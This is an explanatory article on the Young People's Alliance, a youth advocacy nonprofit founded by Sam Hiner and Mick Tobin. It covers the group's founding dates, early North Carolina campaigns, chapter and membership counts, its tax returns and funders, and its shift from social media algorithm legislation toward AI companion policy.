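# The Young People's Alliance: founding, growth and the move from social media to AI under Sam Hiner

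## How two North Carolina students started the group

The Young People's Alliance (YPA) is a US nonprofit that organizes students to lobby lawmakers on issues affecting their generation. Sam Hiner and Mick Tobin, childhood friends from Mooresville, North Carolina, started it in high school. It grew while Hiner studied at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and Tobin at Duke University. Hiner now leads it from Washington, D.C.

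YPA had five full-time employees in January 2026, according to *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people*, a profile on UNC-Chapel Hill's website. A youth group this small appears in debates on AI policy because legislators treat AI partly as a child safety issue, and YPA's lobbyists are barely older than the people AI rules would protect. The group's earlier work on the algorithms that choose what social media users see also led it to AI. UNC-Chapel Hill credits YPA's Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition with prompting bills in several states to protect children who use AI.

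YPA consists of two legal entities. The Young People's Alliance Education Fund (the Education Fund) is a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for candidates. Young People's Alliance (the advocacy arm) is a 501(c)(4), the status for social welfare groups. It may lobby without a set limit, but its donors get no deduction. Form 990 is the yearly public return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, officers and programs. These details matter here because some of the dates given for YPA's founding are really dates of paperwork.

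### From Mooresville to UNC and Duke

*Mick Tobin, Behind the Badge*, an interview Tobin gave to Theta Chi, his fraternity at Duke, has the most specific account of how the group began. He recalls that he and Hiner were in high school and objected to the North Carolina legislature limiting a governor's powers before that governor took office. Tobin calls this "an unfair workaround of what voters had chosen." The two drafted a bill to moderate the practice, met dozens of legislators over Zoom during the pandemic, and found one willing to introduce it. The bill died in committee, but Tobin says he loved the process.

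He does not name the governor or the year. The description fits December 2016, when the Republican majority in the legislature cut the powers of Governor-elect Roy Cooper, a Democrat, weeks before he took office.

Hiner's account is broader. He told UNC-Chapel Hill that he was watching what happened in state legislatures and felt that "we had no control as young people of our democracy." According to the university's profile, he and Tobin began emailing politicians about child marriage, road safety, addictive social media and its algorithms, and young people's chances of getting an education, a career and a home. That list probably combines issues from several years. It omits the governor's powers, which Tobin puts first. And in *Sam Hiner*, a profile for Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights of Hiner as one of its "Young Defenders," Graeme Strickland describes social media as the issue the pair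 encountered on campus, after high school.

Strickland also calls the 2023 social media bill YPA's first piece of legislation. Tobin describes an earlier bill that went nowhere, which contradicts Strickland unless one counts only bills from after the group legally existed. There is little reason to doubt Tobin, since he was there and his account is unflattering.

The pandemic made this easier because two teenagers could reach a lawmaker by sending a Zoom link. They also ran voter registration drives. But some of the people they approached dismissed them as "too young," Tobin says, and Hiner told Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights that "simply going in there as an individual young person wasn't enough" to win a say in policy. In his experience, an organization with members and money got further.

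Hiner studied economics and sociology at UNC, and Tobin went to Duke, in nearby Durham. They set up a YPA chapter on each campus and recruited members through conversations, events and meetings with legislators. By April 2023 Hiner, then a sophomore, had spent weeks commuting between campus and Raleigh, the state capital, to gather support for the social media bill, according to Chapelboro's *College Student Group Leads NC Bill to Boost Privacy*.

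Local news outlets began covering the group around then, which may be why people often think YPA began at UNC. It grew there but began earlier, and both founders say they started it in high school. So do Strickland and student journalists at Howard University, in The Hilltop's *Howard Opens a Young People’s Alliance Chapter*. Accounts of the founding also tend to leave out Tobin. Chapelboro introduced Hiner alone as "founder and executive director," and Strickland mentions a friend without naming him. Tobin says he helped draft the first bill and lobby for it, and UNC-Chapel Hill calls the two men co-founders.

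### When the group began

UNC-Chapel Hill dates the founding to May 2020. That date marks when two friends began working together toward a common purpose, which required no formal filing. Speaking in the winter of 2025–26, after *Forbes* had put the pair on its 30 Under 30 list, Tobin said they had been at work for five and a half years, which also puts the start in mid-2020. Both dates depend at least partly on the founders' memories, though the Zoom meetings are consistent with them.

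Hiner was a university sophomore in April 2023, so he would normally have started in the fall of 2021 and been finishing his third year of high school in May 2020.

The later dates are for the group's legal entities. Both reportedly give 2021 as their year of formation on Form 990, although Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists 2022 for the Education Fund. The most widely visible date is also 2022. It comes from InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups and their funders, whose entry *Young People's Alliance* describes the group as "founded 2022," with tax exemption from July 1, 2022. But the entry gives the Education Fund's tax number, so its founding date is for the charity and falls two years after Hiner and Tobin started lobbying.

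InfluenceWatch also traces the group's origins much further back, to late 2016, when it says Hiner and Tobin began looking for ways to oppose Republican initiatives in the state legislature. This is hard to take at face value, because Hiner was 22 in January 2026, so in late 2016 he was 12 or 13 and probably in eighth grade. The same entry says he started meeting elected officials "while in high school," which he can't have entered before the fall of 2017.

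Read more charitably, the date in "activism opposed to Republican initiatives in the North Carolina state legislature in late ..." may refer to the initiatives rather than the activism, since the legislature moved against Cooper in late 2016. If so, InfluenceWatch and Tobin are describing the same grievance, and the boys acted on it some years later. A 13-year-old may well have been angry about it at the time, but nothing suggests he was lobbying.

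It is harder to tell how partisan the early aims were. The entry in InfluenceWatch, which is published by the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, twice describes Hiner as setting out to oppose Republican initiatives. One of those passages cites his own Medium post of November 15, 2021, "A Year in Political Advocacy." Tobin calls their first bill nonpartisan. Both descriptions can be accurate. A rule against stripping an incoming governor's powers would bind whichever party held the legislature, but it was prompted by Republicans acting against a Democrat. A conservative publisher has some reason to stress the conflict with Republicans, and a group that wants votes from both parties has as much reason to stress that the rule would apply to both.

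The post's title also refers to a year of advocacy, which would have begun in late 2020 if counted back from November 2021. That fits a founding in May 2020 but not one in 2016. The post's web address suggests that it appeared in a Medium publication called NC for Better Government, so the pair may have used another name at first.

By 2021 their causes had brought them close to a Republican, Vickie Sawyer, the state senator from Mooresville. She sponsored both the child marriage law and the changes to the rules for teenage drivers.

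### The child marriage law

UNC-Chapel Hill reports that YPA "contributed to existing efforts" in North Carolina to pass legislation ending child marriage. But the legislation did not end child marriage.

Until 2021, the state let 14- and 15-year-olds marry if a court authorized it and the couple were expecting a child together or already had one. People aged 16 and 17 could marry with a parent's written consent. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2021-119* (2021), which Cooper signed on August 26 of that year, made it unlawful for anyone under 16 to marry, with no exception for pregnancy. Those aged 16 and 17 may still marry someone no more than four years older if they have either the written consent of a parent or guardian or an order from a district court. To grant an order, a judge must find that the minor can take on the responsibilities of marriage and that the marriage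 serves the minor's best interest. If all the minor's living parents object, the judge must start by presuming that it does not.

The women's rights and child protection groups that pushed for the law had wanted a minimum age of 18 with no exceptions, which six states then had, according to the Salisbury Post's *Minimum age to marry in NC now 16*. When Cooper signed the bill, he called it "an important step toward ending child marriage" but regretted that it didn't raise the age to 18. Sawyer had also wanted 18 at first, but fellow legislators resisted, and the coalition behind the bill settled for 16 so as not to lose everything, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Child Marriage Doesn’t Discriminate*. The bill's original title covered only the four-year limit on the age gap, and a Senate amendment added the new minimum age to the title, according to the UNC School of Government's bill summary,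 *Max 4-Yr Age Diff to Marry Under 18 Yrs* (2021).

Cardinal & Pine describes the law as the result of a years-long campaign by lawmakers of both parties, advocacy organizations and others. YPA was fifteen months old when Cooper signed the law, so it can only have joined the campaign late. "Contributed to existing efforts" is about as much as anyone could claim for the group, and even that seems to rest on the founders' word. It is unknown which legislators they met about the bill or whether they changed any votes.

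The child marriage bill became law around the time Hiner would have arrived at UNC, so if he and Tobin helped pass it, they did so while in high school. InfluenceWatch instead says that Hiner recruited fellow UNC students for the campaign and formed YPA only afterwards.

### The rules for teenage drivers

The second early campaign concerned teen driving. UNC-Chapel Hill describes it as a contribution to legislation "protecting teen drivers," Tobin as work on "improving teen road safety," and InfluenceWatch as support for longer probationary periods for new drivers. All three descriptions point toward stricter rules, but the laws North Carolina passed in these years loosened them.

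In North Carolina, a teenager first gets a learner's permit, which allows only supervised driving, and after a waiting period can apply for a limited provisional license. That license allows driving alone, though generally not after 9 p.m. or with more than one passenger under 21. The wait was 12 months for more than two decades. Then the pandemic closed driving schools and halted road tests, and thousands of teenagers fell behind. Chatham News + Record's *‘Thank you Roy’* reports that Cooper signed Senate Bill 69 on May 24, 2021, temporarily cutting the wait to six months.

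According to Denning (2023), in *General Assembly Loosens Requirements for Teen Licensure*, the legislature then extended the six-month rule to the end of 2022, revived it for 2023, and set the period at nine months from January 2024. The 2023 law also relaxed the passenger limit, allowing a young driver with a family member under 21 in the car to take one more student directly to or from school. Safety advocates objected to loosening a system associated with a lower risk of crashes among teenagers. Cooper shared the concern and let the bill become law without his signature.

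Neither the founders nor the university has said which bill the campaign to protect teen drivers involved. YPA may have sided with the safety advocates and helped to limit the damage from the 2021 bill. Earlier versions of that bill would have permanently shortened the wait to six or nine months, as Insurance Journal's *Timing of Young Driver Learner's Permit Cut in Half* (2021) reported, but the final version was temporary. The founders may instead have worked on another measure. Until someone names a bill, the campaign is better treated as a cause YPA took up than as a law it helped to pass.

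It was also an issue on which other teenagers were asking for the opposite. CityView's *Lawmakers debate changes to rules for young drivers* reports that Sawyer defended the 2023 bill as a response to requests from young drivers and said it would bring North Carolina closer to Virginia and South Carolina. This was awkward for a group that seeks legislators' attention by saying it speaks for young people. Hiner has since acknowledged to UNC-Chapel Hill that young people are not monolithic and that their opinions are not "defined by what youth activists think."

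The nine-month period was still in force in February 2026. Researchers at UNC's Highway Safety Research Center told NC Health News (2026) that nobody has studied how the change from 12 months affected safety.

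## Chapters, members and staff

YPA had nine chapters in October 2023, all in North Carolina. In January 2026 it had 65 chapters and 1,800 members, according to UNC-Chapel Hill. It is hard to say how fast the group grew because the counts published between those dates measure different things, and almost all of those counts come from YPA itself.

### Counting chapters

The earliest figure is from October 2022, when Tobin, then a Duke sophomore and YPA's operations director, was working with students at seven North Carolina universities, according to The Duke Chronicle's *'Too many people take voting for granted'* (2022). A year later, InfluenceWatch listed nine chapters, a figure it took from YPA's website.

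For 2024, YPA reported much larger numbers, operating on "55 colleges and high schools across the country" and reaching 60,000 students. The numbers appear in AFA Action's *The Young People's Alliance* (2025), an op-ed from the lobbying affiliate of the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group. In it, Aundrea Gomez, who had no obvious reason to flatter YPA, argues that it is a progressive organization presenting itself as nonpartisan.

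On November 17, 2025, The Hilltop reported a lower figure, chapters on 26 campuses, which it also took from YPA's website. About two months later, the university's profile of Hiner put the number of chapters at 65.

These figures probably count different things, since otherwise YPA would have shrunk by half after 2024 and then more than doubled over one winter. A chapter is a student group that organizes under YPA's name on one campus, but YPA can also work at a school without a chapter, such as by helping other students put on an event. YPA said it reached its 60,000 students mainly through Democracy Day, a campus event that encourages students to vote, so many of the 55 schools may have hosted an event without having a lasting group. The 55 also includes high schools, which the 26 may not.

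The jump from 26 to 65 is harder to explain this way, since both figures are for chapters. Some of the growth may be real, because YPA was expanding that fall. Its chapter at the University of California, San Diego, registered as a student organization on October 31, 2025, according to the university, and Howard's was taking applications in November. But opening 39 more chapters in about two months, during final exams and winter break, would have been remarkably fast for a group with five full-time employees. More likely, the website was out of date or the 65 includes high school groups that the website left out. The figures support a count of nine chapters in late 2023 and somewhere between 26 and 65 about two years later.

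There is no earlier membership figure to compare with this one. The closest comes from around the time of the 2023 social media bill, when a profile by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights mentioned more than 30 students leading work on their own policy interests. Those students were a core of activists, and YPA may have had many other members at the time.

With 1,800 members and 65 chapters, YPA averages about 28 members per chapter, a respectable size for a student club. The original chapters at UNC and Duke probably differ greatly in size from those a few months old, and the average is only accurate if every member belongs to a chapter. People join through an online form, the *YPA Membership Form*, which lists the benefits as training, mentorship, meetings with policy leaders, trips to Washington and a chance at paid fellowships. YPA has not said whether it removes people who graduate or stop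 taking part, so 1,800 could be the number of active members or the number who ever signed up.

Members do not appear to have a vote. In its 2024 tax return, which the website Siviq republishes, the Education Fund reported having local chapters but no members in the legal sense and no one with the power to elect its board. The advocacy arm may have different rules.

The January 2026 figures appear to be the latest available. YPA was still active in August 2026, when it signed EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), which asked a Senate committee to approve a bill on children's privacy and AI. The letter contains no information about YPA's size.

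### Starting a chapter at Howard

The chapter at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., was recruiting its first members in November 2025. Safiatou Doukoure, a senior political science major and a co-founder of the chapter, told The Hilltop that she wanted students to have a place to work together "outside of party lines and allegiance." Students in any major can apply, and Doukoure recruits by walking up to people on campus.

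She admitted that she has trouble getting applicants. Students tend to "get a little shy" when she brings up a political organization, and she thinks they fear being attacked for their beliefs. They become more willing to sign up once she assures them this won't happen. Lauren Hatten, a junior in the chapter, described the same difficulty and said the group was trying to make its meetings feel approachable. YPA's claim to be bipartisan is useful in lobbying, and at Howard it also seems to help with recruiting.

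Doukoure said the chapter is "solely focusing on Howard issues" for now because it wants to build a base among students before working with other youth groups in the city. She did not say which issues. The chapter still reflects YPA's national agenda. Its president and vice president had already lobbied on Capitol Hill for YPA, and Hatten cited AI taking jobs, the cost of living and what graduates can afford as reasons for students to join. YPA makes nearly the same pitch on its membership form, where it tells recruits that AI threatens to worsen a shortage of economic opportunity, an affordability crisis and a loss of community.

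The San Diego chapter has a different emphasis. It told UC San Diego that every quarter it planned to host legislators as speakers, hold parties for debates and elections, and run voter registration drives. The chapter's statement of purpose includes advocacy to policymakers but mentions neither AI nor social media. The university lists three students as the chapter's principal members.

These differences affect how much weight a legislator should give to YPA's membership when its staff lobby on AI. Joining to register voters in San Diego, or to change something at Howard, is weak evidence that a student agrees with YPA about chatbots, though the student may well agree. YPA does not appear to have published a poll or vote of its members on this.

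### Registering voters

Voter education and registration is the larger of the Education Fund's two programs. In an early example, YPA and the campus group Duke Votes held a Democracy Day at Duke on October 28, 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Local artists played outside the early voting site, where students could register and vote in one visit and get free tacos and ice cream. Elected officials talked with students at a table elsewhere on campus. Tobin told The Duke Chronicle that he hoped the event would counter "present bias," which leads busy students to put off voting.

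In an op-ed for AFA Action, Gomez argues that Democracy Day programs are officially nonpartisan but often reflect progressive themes. Gomez cites a Democracy Day at Stanford that addressed the "Rise of the Far Right," but offers no evidence that YPA organized it. The event at Duke is a better test and gives the argument some support. The main speaker, Michael Steele, once chaired the Republican National Committee but had backed Joe Biden in 2020, and the three state legislators named in the student newspaper were all Democrats. But Durham is heavily Democratic, so almost any event there with local legislators would have had a similar lineup.

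By 2024 the program was much bigger. According to the return on Siviq, the Education Fund reported that it had:

- registered over 2,750 voters
- had conversations with 28,000 students about civic engagement
- brought 7,500 students to events
- informed over 100,000 students about voting resources.

That is roughly one registration for every ten conversations, and an average of about 50 registrations for each of the 55 colleges and high schools.

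All four figures count activity. They do not show how many of the students voted, how many would have registered anyway in a presidential election year, or whether YPA has changed any policy. To estimate its effect on turnout, YPA would have to check the people it registered against public voting records and compare them with similar students it had not reached. It does not appear to have published such a comparison. The figure of 100,000 is the least informative, since it could include anyone who received an email or saw a post.

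The tax return's figures are also hard to reconcile with YPA's statement that it had reached 60,000 students through "in-person mobilizations." The conversations and event attendance in the return account for at most 35,500 students. The larger number may cover a different period or include briefer contacts, such as students walking past a table.

### The staff

The 2024 return lists four officers and their average weekly hours at the Education Fund and at related organizations, presumably the advocacy arm.

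| Officer | Title in 2024 | Hours at the Education Fund | Hours at related organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava Smithing | Advocacy Director | 8 | 32 |
| Alexandre Dray | Director of Field Operations | 27 | 3 |
| Sam Hiner | Executive Director | 27 | 3 |
| Colby Kelley | Compliance Director | 5 | 5 |

Together they worked 110 hours a week, slightly less than three full-time jobs. Only Smithing worked full time, mostly for the advocacy arm. Dray worked mostly for the Education Fund. The Education Fund reported having no employees but also reported paying salaries that year, so its employee count doesn't show how many other people worked for it.

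Tobin is not among the officers, and his current role at YPA is unclear. Smithing may have taken over some of his work, since *Ava Smithing*, a biography published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes her as director of advocacy and operations. She worked with YPA on its 2023 social media bill before graduating from the Stevens Institute of Technology with a business degree.

By January 2026, YPA had five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers, according to UNC-Chapel Hill. The university does not describe what the part-time workers do. Many are probably students, because YPA offers its members paid fellowships and 70 workers would be enough for about one paid organizer per chapter. If so, some people are counted in both the staff and membership figures.

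Hiner and Smithing have both stayed at YPA. Smithing was still advocacy director on January 13, 2026, when Hughes (2026) profiled her in *Privacy Corner* for the legal news service Law360. Hiner spoke for YPA in an interview about holding social media companies accountable, listed on PlayPodcasts under April 7, 2026. Sparkle Rainey has served as YPA's communications director and has argued in the Washington Examiner for limits on AI companions. It is unclear whether Dray and Kelley still hold their posts.

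### Hiner's role and the AARP model

Hiner is in charge of YPA's strategy, lobbies and meets politicians. In early 2026 he was also preparing a campaign called "Declaration for the American Dream." He told UNC-Chapel Hill that the group's many causes are all about access to the American dream, which he breaks down into opportunity, affordability and community. He ran YPA while still a student, which probably explains the 30-hour weeks in the 2024 return.

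Hiner and Tobin made the *Forbes* 30 Under 30 list in the Social Impact category. This may help them get meetings, but the list is an award for promising people and should not count as independent evidence of YPA's results.

Hiner's long-term goal is for YPA to become "the AARP for young people." AARP, founded in 1958, is the largest US lobby for people aged 50 and over and has a legal structure like YPA's. Its tens of millions of members pay dues and get discounts and other services, and it earns much of its income by licensing its name to insurers and other companies. Legislators listen to it partly because older Americans vote at high rates.

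The resemblance does not yet go much further. YPA's 1,800 members are a tiny fraction of AARP's, and the Education Fund reported no income from membership dues in 2024. Young people vote less often than older people, which is one reason for YPA's voter work but also reduces its influence with politicians in the meantime. Turnover is also a problem, because a student who joins YPA in the first year of college will usually graduate within four years, while someone who joins AARP at 50 can remain a member for decades. Each chapter then has to find new leaders. Doukoure, a senior, was due to leave Howard soon after helping to start its chapter. To keep members after college, YPA would need to give them a reason to stay, such as the kind of services AARP sells to retirees, or local groups for people who have started work.

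Hiner faces the same problem, since a group led by and for young people cannot keep the same director indefinitely. He wants YPA to last as long as AARP has and plans to hand it over to someone younger when he gets older, though he did not give a date.

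## Legal structure and sources of money

YPA's two legal bodies share staff. The Education Fund (tax number 88-3062059) runs the payroll for people who work for both, and the advocacy arm (87-3604545) repays its share based on the hours they work for it. The advocacy arm reported that share as $65,430 in its 2024 return on Siviq.

Without the repayment, tax-deductible gifts to the charity would have subsidized lobbying. The officers' pay fits the stated rule almost exactly. The advocacy arm accounted for 80% of Smithing's hours and pay and 10% of Hiner's.

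Each organization has its own board. In 2024 the Education Fund's directors were Alex Ames, Zack Czajkowski, Chase Gaines and Bob Phillips. The advocacy arm's directors were Andrew Brennen, Ishvaraus Davis, Jay Derr, Tiffany Gladney, Patrick Lyden and Wilson Moore. Nobody sat on both boards, and neither organization paid its directors. But the same four officers ran both organizations, each of which reported having no conflict-of-interest policy. The law doesn't require one, though it would be useful for two organizations that share managers and bill each other.

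### Income and spending in 2024

| | Education Fund | Advocacy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $456,823 | $278,252 |
| Expenses | $238,498 | $144,679 |
| Surplus | $218,325 | $133,573 |
| Assets on January 1 | $6,860 | $34,865 |
| Assets on December 31 | $225,185 | $168,438 |

Adding the two columns gives revenue of $735,075 and expenses of $383,177, but both totals may be too high. The Education Fund may have recorded the whole joint payroll as its own expense and the repayment as income. If so, the $65,430 repayment is counted twice, and removing the duplicate leaves revenue of $669,645 and expenses of $317,747. If it instead subtracted the repayment from its payroll costs before reporting them, the original totals are correct.

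It is unclear from the returns which it did. The Education Fund reported no contributions from related organizations and had no separate income line for the repayment, which suggests that it subtracted the money. But it also reported $177,841 in officers' pay, more than the $139,845 that the four officers earned from both bodies combined, so the figure must include something else. The Education Fund also valued the shared staff at $88,817, $23,387 more than the advocacy arm did, though both said they had based the figure on hours worked.

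The combined surplus is $351,898 either way, because double counting would raise revenue and expenses equally. YPA kept about half of what it took in during 2024. It ended the year with $393,623 and no debts, enough for about another year at the same rate of spending.

Gifts to the Education Fund rose from $7,500 in 2022 to $79,000 in 2023 and $444,649 in 2024, according to its return on Siviq. The advocacy arm did not have to report its gifts in earlier years, so its growth shows only in its assets, which nearly quintupled during 2024.

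Hiner, the executive director, earned $32,043 for 30 hours a week, or about $20.50 an hour. The Education Fund paid $28,839 of this and the advocacy arm paid $3,204. Smithing earned $65,306 for full-time work, Dray $36,996 and Kelley $5,500. Smithing and Dray worked under Hiner but earned more than he did, both in total and per hour. According to the Education Fund, Hiner set pay rates while drawing up the budget, and independent board members reviewed and approved the officers' pay. The advocacy arm reported no such process.

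These pay figures are easy to misread because each organization's return lists what an officer earned from both. Siviq ranks the Education Fund's top officer pay above that of 92% of similar nonprofits, but that pay is Smithing's, and the Fund paid only $13,061 of it. In the original returns, YPA mistakenly entered each officer's combined pay a second time as "other compensation," which would have put Hiner's pay at $64,086. It later amended both returns to correct this.

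### Spending by program

Each body reported two programs in 2024.

| Program | Body | Spending | Revenue assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter engagement | Education Fund | $150,129 | $320,870 |
| Technology research and coalitions | Education Fund | $86,869 | $125,000 |
| Technology legislation | Advocacy arm | $71,045 | $58,200 |
| Economic opportunity | Advocacy arm | $73,382 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $381,425 | $704,070 |

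The two technology programs together cost $157,914, or 41% of program spending, compared with 39% for voter engagement and 19% for economic opportunity. Technology led voter engagement by less than $8,000, so any double counting of the payroll could easily change the order.

YPA divided its revenue differently, assigning only $183,200 (26%) to technology, against 46% to voter engagement and 28% to economic opportunity. The advocacy arm spent $12,845 more on technology than it had assigned, but little more than a third of the $200,000 for economic opportunity. Grants often arrive well before the work they pay for, so much of that $200,000 may have been for 2025 or later. This would fit YPA's description of its economic work in 2024 as research and a policy platform to support "future organizing."

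The IRS intends the revenue column for money that a program earns, such as fees. YPA's programs earned none, and YPA appears to have divided its donations among them instead. The 26% may reflect what donors asked for, or only how YPA's staff chose to divide the money.

Both organizations reported spending nothing on management, although they employed a compliance director and paid for corporate filings, so their program figures must include some overhead.

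### Errors and gaps in the returns

No outside accountant audited or reviewed either set of accounts, which is common for nonprofits of this size. Several entries are clearly wrong or inconsistent:

- Both bodies reported having no voting board members, though they listed ten directors between them.
- The Education Fund entered zero for its revenue in 2023, but elsewhere in the same return reported $79,000 in gifts that year.
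- The advocacy arm classed the Education Fund as a private foundation, while the Education Fund classed itself as a public charity.
- The Education Fund's payroll taxes were about a quarter of its reported salaries. An employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax is 7.65%, so the figure probably includes tax withheld from workers' own pay.

These look like the mistakes of a young organization preparing its own paperwork. The main totals are more consistent, since in both returns revenue minus expenses equals the change in assets to the dollar. The figures show YPA's approximate size but are not reliable enough for detailed comparisons between programs.

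Little else is available to check them against. According to Cause IQ, the Education Fund's only filing for 2022 was Form 990-N, a short electronic notice for very small nonprofits that contains no accounts. Charity Navigator's *Young Peoples Alliance Education Fund* gives the charity no accountability score because public data is lacking. Siviq lists no returns after those for 2024, so there are no public accounts for the period in which YPA reported growing to 65 chapters.

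### Known funders

YPA's best-documented funder is the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from foundations and other donors for youth-led work on technology. The fund has chosen YPA in all three rounds. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, co-founded the fund with Hopelab and Susan Crown Exchange, according to Susan Crown Exchange's *Responsible Tech Youth Power Fund*.

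| Announced | Total for the round | Recipients | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2 million | 26 | $25,000 to $200,000 |
| February 2025 | $2.4 million | 18 | $50,000 to $125,000 |
| April 2026 | $1.9 million | 24 | $50,000 to $100,000 |

The 2023 award appears in Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023). The range of grants appears in the call for applications, which Grantable reproduces in *Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund Grant*. The second award appears in Susan Crown Exchange's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025), and the third in a press release from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026).

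None of these gives YPA's own amount, but the tax return narrows down the first one. The Education Fund received $79,000 in gifts from all donors in 2023, so the grant can't have been larger than that unless some of it arrived later. The average grant in the round was about $77,000. If YPA got close to the average, the Youth Power Fund supplied nearly all of the charity's income that year.

The same cannot be true of 2024, because the Youth Power Fund announced no new round that year. Even if a $200,000 grant from 2023 had been paid entirely in 2024, it would have covered less than half of the $444,649. Much of the money that allowed YPA to build a real payroll probably came from donors whose names are not public.

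Omidyar Network may be one of YPA's funders, but the evidence is weak. According to InfluenceWatch, YPA's website listed it as a partner in October 2023. That could refer to a direct grant or only to Omidyar's role in the Youth Power Fund, which YPA listed separately.

YPA has also received money from at least one AI safety funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* lists a grant for "a bipartisan youth-led AI framework and building a civil society coalition." The recipient was the Education Fund, according to Granted AI's copy of the list. The institute planned to make its decisions in June 2025 and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000, but it has not published YPA's amount. The bottom of that range equals the largest grant available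 in the Youth Power Fund's 2026 round.

All of these grants went to the charity or came from programs that fund charities. The advocacy arm, which was set up to lobby, raised $275,825 in 2024, only $4,425 of it from fundraising events. None of its donors are publicly known. US law generally lets both kinds of nonprofit withhold donors' names from the public.

### The dispute over donors and partisanship

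In the 2025 op-ed for AFA Action, Gomez argues that YPA's donors cast doubt on its claims to be grassroots and nonpartisan. Gomez first points to YPA's support for looser zoning, federal rules for online platforms and limits on manipulative business practices, and considers all three to be priorities of the progressive left that expand government control. Gomez adds that two YPA board members founded the Georgia Youth Justice Coalition and the Kentucky Student Voice Team, student groups that emphasize diversity and LGBTQ issues. The two members are apparently Ames and Brennen, who sit on different YPA boards.

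Gomez then names Omidyar Network, Susan Crown Exchange, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation as backers of the Youth Power Fund. Given the size of these partners, Gomez asks whether YPA is truly organic or "a carefully crafted extension of wealthy progressive donors."

The facts about the Youth Power Fund are correct. Archewell Philanthropies' *Investing in the Next Generation of Responsible Technology Leaders* (2026) confirms that the couple's organization still supports it. The fund's first recipients and first call for applications are better evidence of its politics than Gomez offers. The recipients included Gen-Z for Change, which aims to "drive progressive change," and the Seattle Student Union, which campaigns for abortion rights and other progressive causes. In the call for applications, the fund asked groups how they were "disrupting traditional sources and distributions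 of power," which would probably have made a conservative youth group feel unwelcome.

YPA's other partners do little to balance this. In October 2023 its website also listed Common Cause North Carolina and the New North Carolina Project, a voter registration group. Both are usually considered left-leaning, and InfluenceWatch names no conservative partner.

The policy part of the argument is weaker. Gomez wants to "cut red tape" on housing, but some free-market conservatives support allowing apartments on land now zoned only for single-family homes because it removes a restriction on what owners may build. Rules to protect children online also have supporters in both parties.

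YPA does not appear to have answered the op-ed publicly. It describes the Education Fund's outreach as nonpartisan and says the advocacy arm offers young people a way into politics "outside of the political extremes." Both bodies reported that they did not campaign for or against candidates in 2024. This is a narrower claim than the one Gomez attacks, since a group can stay out of elections and still hold mostly progressive views. The Future of Life Institute's grant, which Gomez doesn't mention, gives YPA a practical reason to work with both parties, because the institute said it would prioritize bipartisanship and was unlikely to fund "overly partisan" projects.

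Whether YPA is grassroots depends partly on what the word means. It has real chapters, and its advocacy arm reported 150 volunteers in 2024. But Gomez has a point about money. Members pay no dues, and YPA would have to shrink drastically without large gifts, which its members could not replace.

YPA's funders more likely looked for groups already doing work they liked than chose its causes. Hiner was already lobbying for limits on social media algorithms in April 2023, four months before the Youth Power Fund announced its first grants. The Education Fund also listed AI companions among its subjects for 2024, before the Future of Life Institute was due to choose its recipients, though YPA wrote that description after the year had ended. Neither YPA nor the Education Fund reported holding any donor-restricted money at the end of 2024. If that is right, YPA could spend its savings on whatever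 it chose.

Donors can still influence a group without giving it orders. The Youth Power Fund has narrowed its focus to AI, mental health and climate activism, which gives groups that want another grant a reason to emphasize those subjects. The fund described YPA as a student organizing group in its 2023 and 2025 announcements, but entirely in terms of AI in 2026. YPA may have changed its own priorities, or presented itself in the way most likely to win the grant. Young people have some say in the fund's choices, because it has put former recipients on the committee that selects grantees. Alongside progressive foundations, the fund's backers have since 2025 included Pinterest, a social media company with a direct interest in how governments regulate recommendation algorithms.

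Funding records can show who paid YPA, and sometimes when and for what. Evidence that a donor set its agenda would have to come from grant agreements, board minutes or a change of position that followed a gift, and the published records contain none of these. They also omit every donor to the advocacy arm, where influence over YPA's lobbying would matter most.

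## From social media algorithms to AI companions

YPA turned to AI after failing to pass a law on social media. In both cases, it has argued that companies design products to hold young people's attention against their own interests, and that lawmakers should therefore restrict the design instead of expecting teenagers to resist it.

### House Bill 644

YPA's first technology bill was North Carolina House Bill 644, which legislators filed on April 17, 2023. It dealt with recommendation algorithms, which choose what social media users see, often based on their past behavior. Hiner told Chapelboro that companies build profiles of minors and use the profiles to create echo chambers that keep young users hooked and "warp their perception of reality."

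The amended text of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Social Media Algorithmic Control in IT Act* (2023) covered platforms with more than a million monthly US users. It barred them from using a minor's data to recommend posts, including data on which accounts the minor followed. Platforms could still show posts from those accounts in chronological order. They also could not use a minor's data to target ads, though they could show ads related to a search the minor had just made. Hiner expected the resulting feeds to contain friends' posts and posts popular with everyone.

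Adults would have received personalized recommendations only if they agreed to them, and platforms would have had to work fully for anyone who refused. Platforms would have had to ask users their age but not to check the answer. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 18 would therefore have lost the protection of the ban on personalized recommendations, but could still have refused them as an adult could.

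Hiner emailed several lawmakers before Representative Jeff McNeely, a Republican, agreed to help. YPA then worked on the bill's text with legislative staff, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights. The bill itself is good evidence of YPA's involvement, since it would have given the group a seat on a new 21-member task force on data privacy. The governor would have filled that seat on the recommendation of YPA's head. The children's advocacy group NC Child was to get a seat in the same way.

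The technology industry objected to the bill. On April 25, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wrote to the committee considering it. The group shared the legislators' concern and supported more study of automated systems, but called the bill "not the solution" (CCIA, 2023). Hiner recalls companies warning that any regulation would "break the algorithms."

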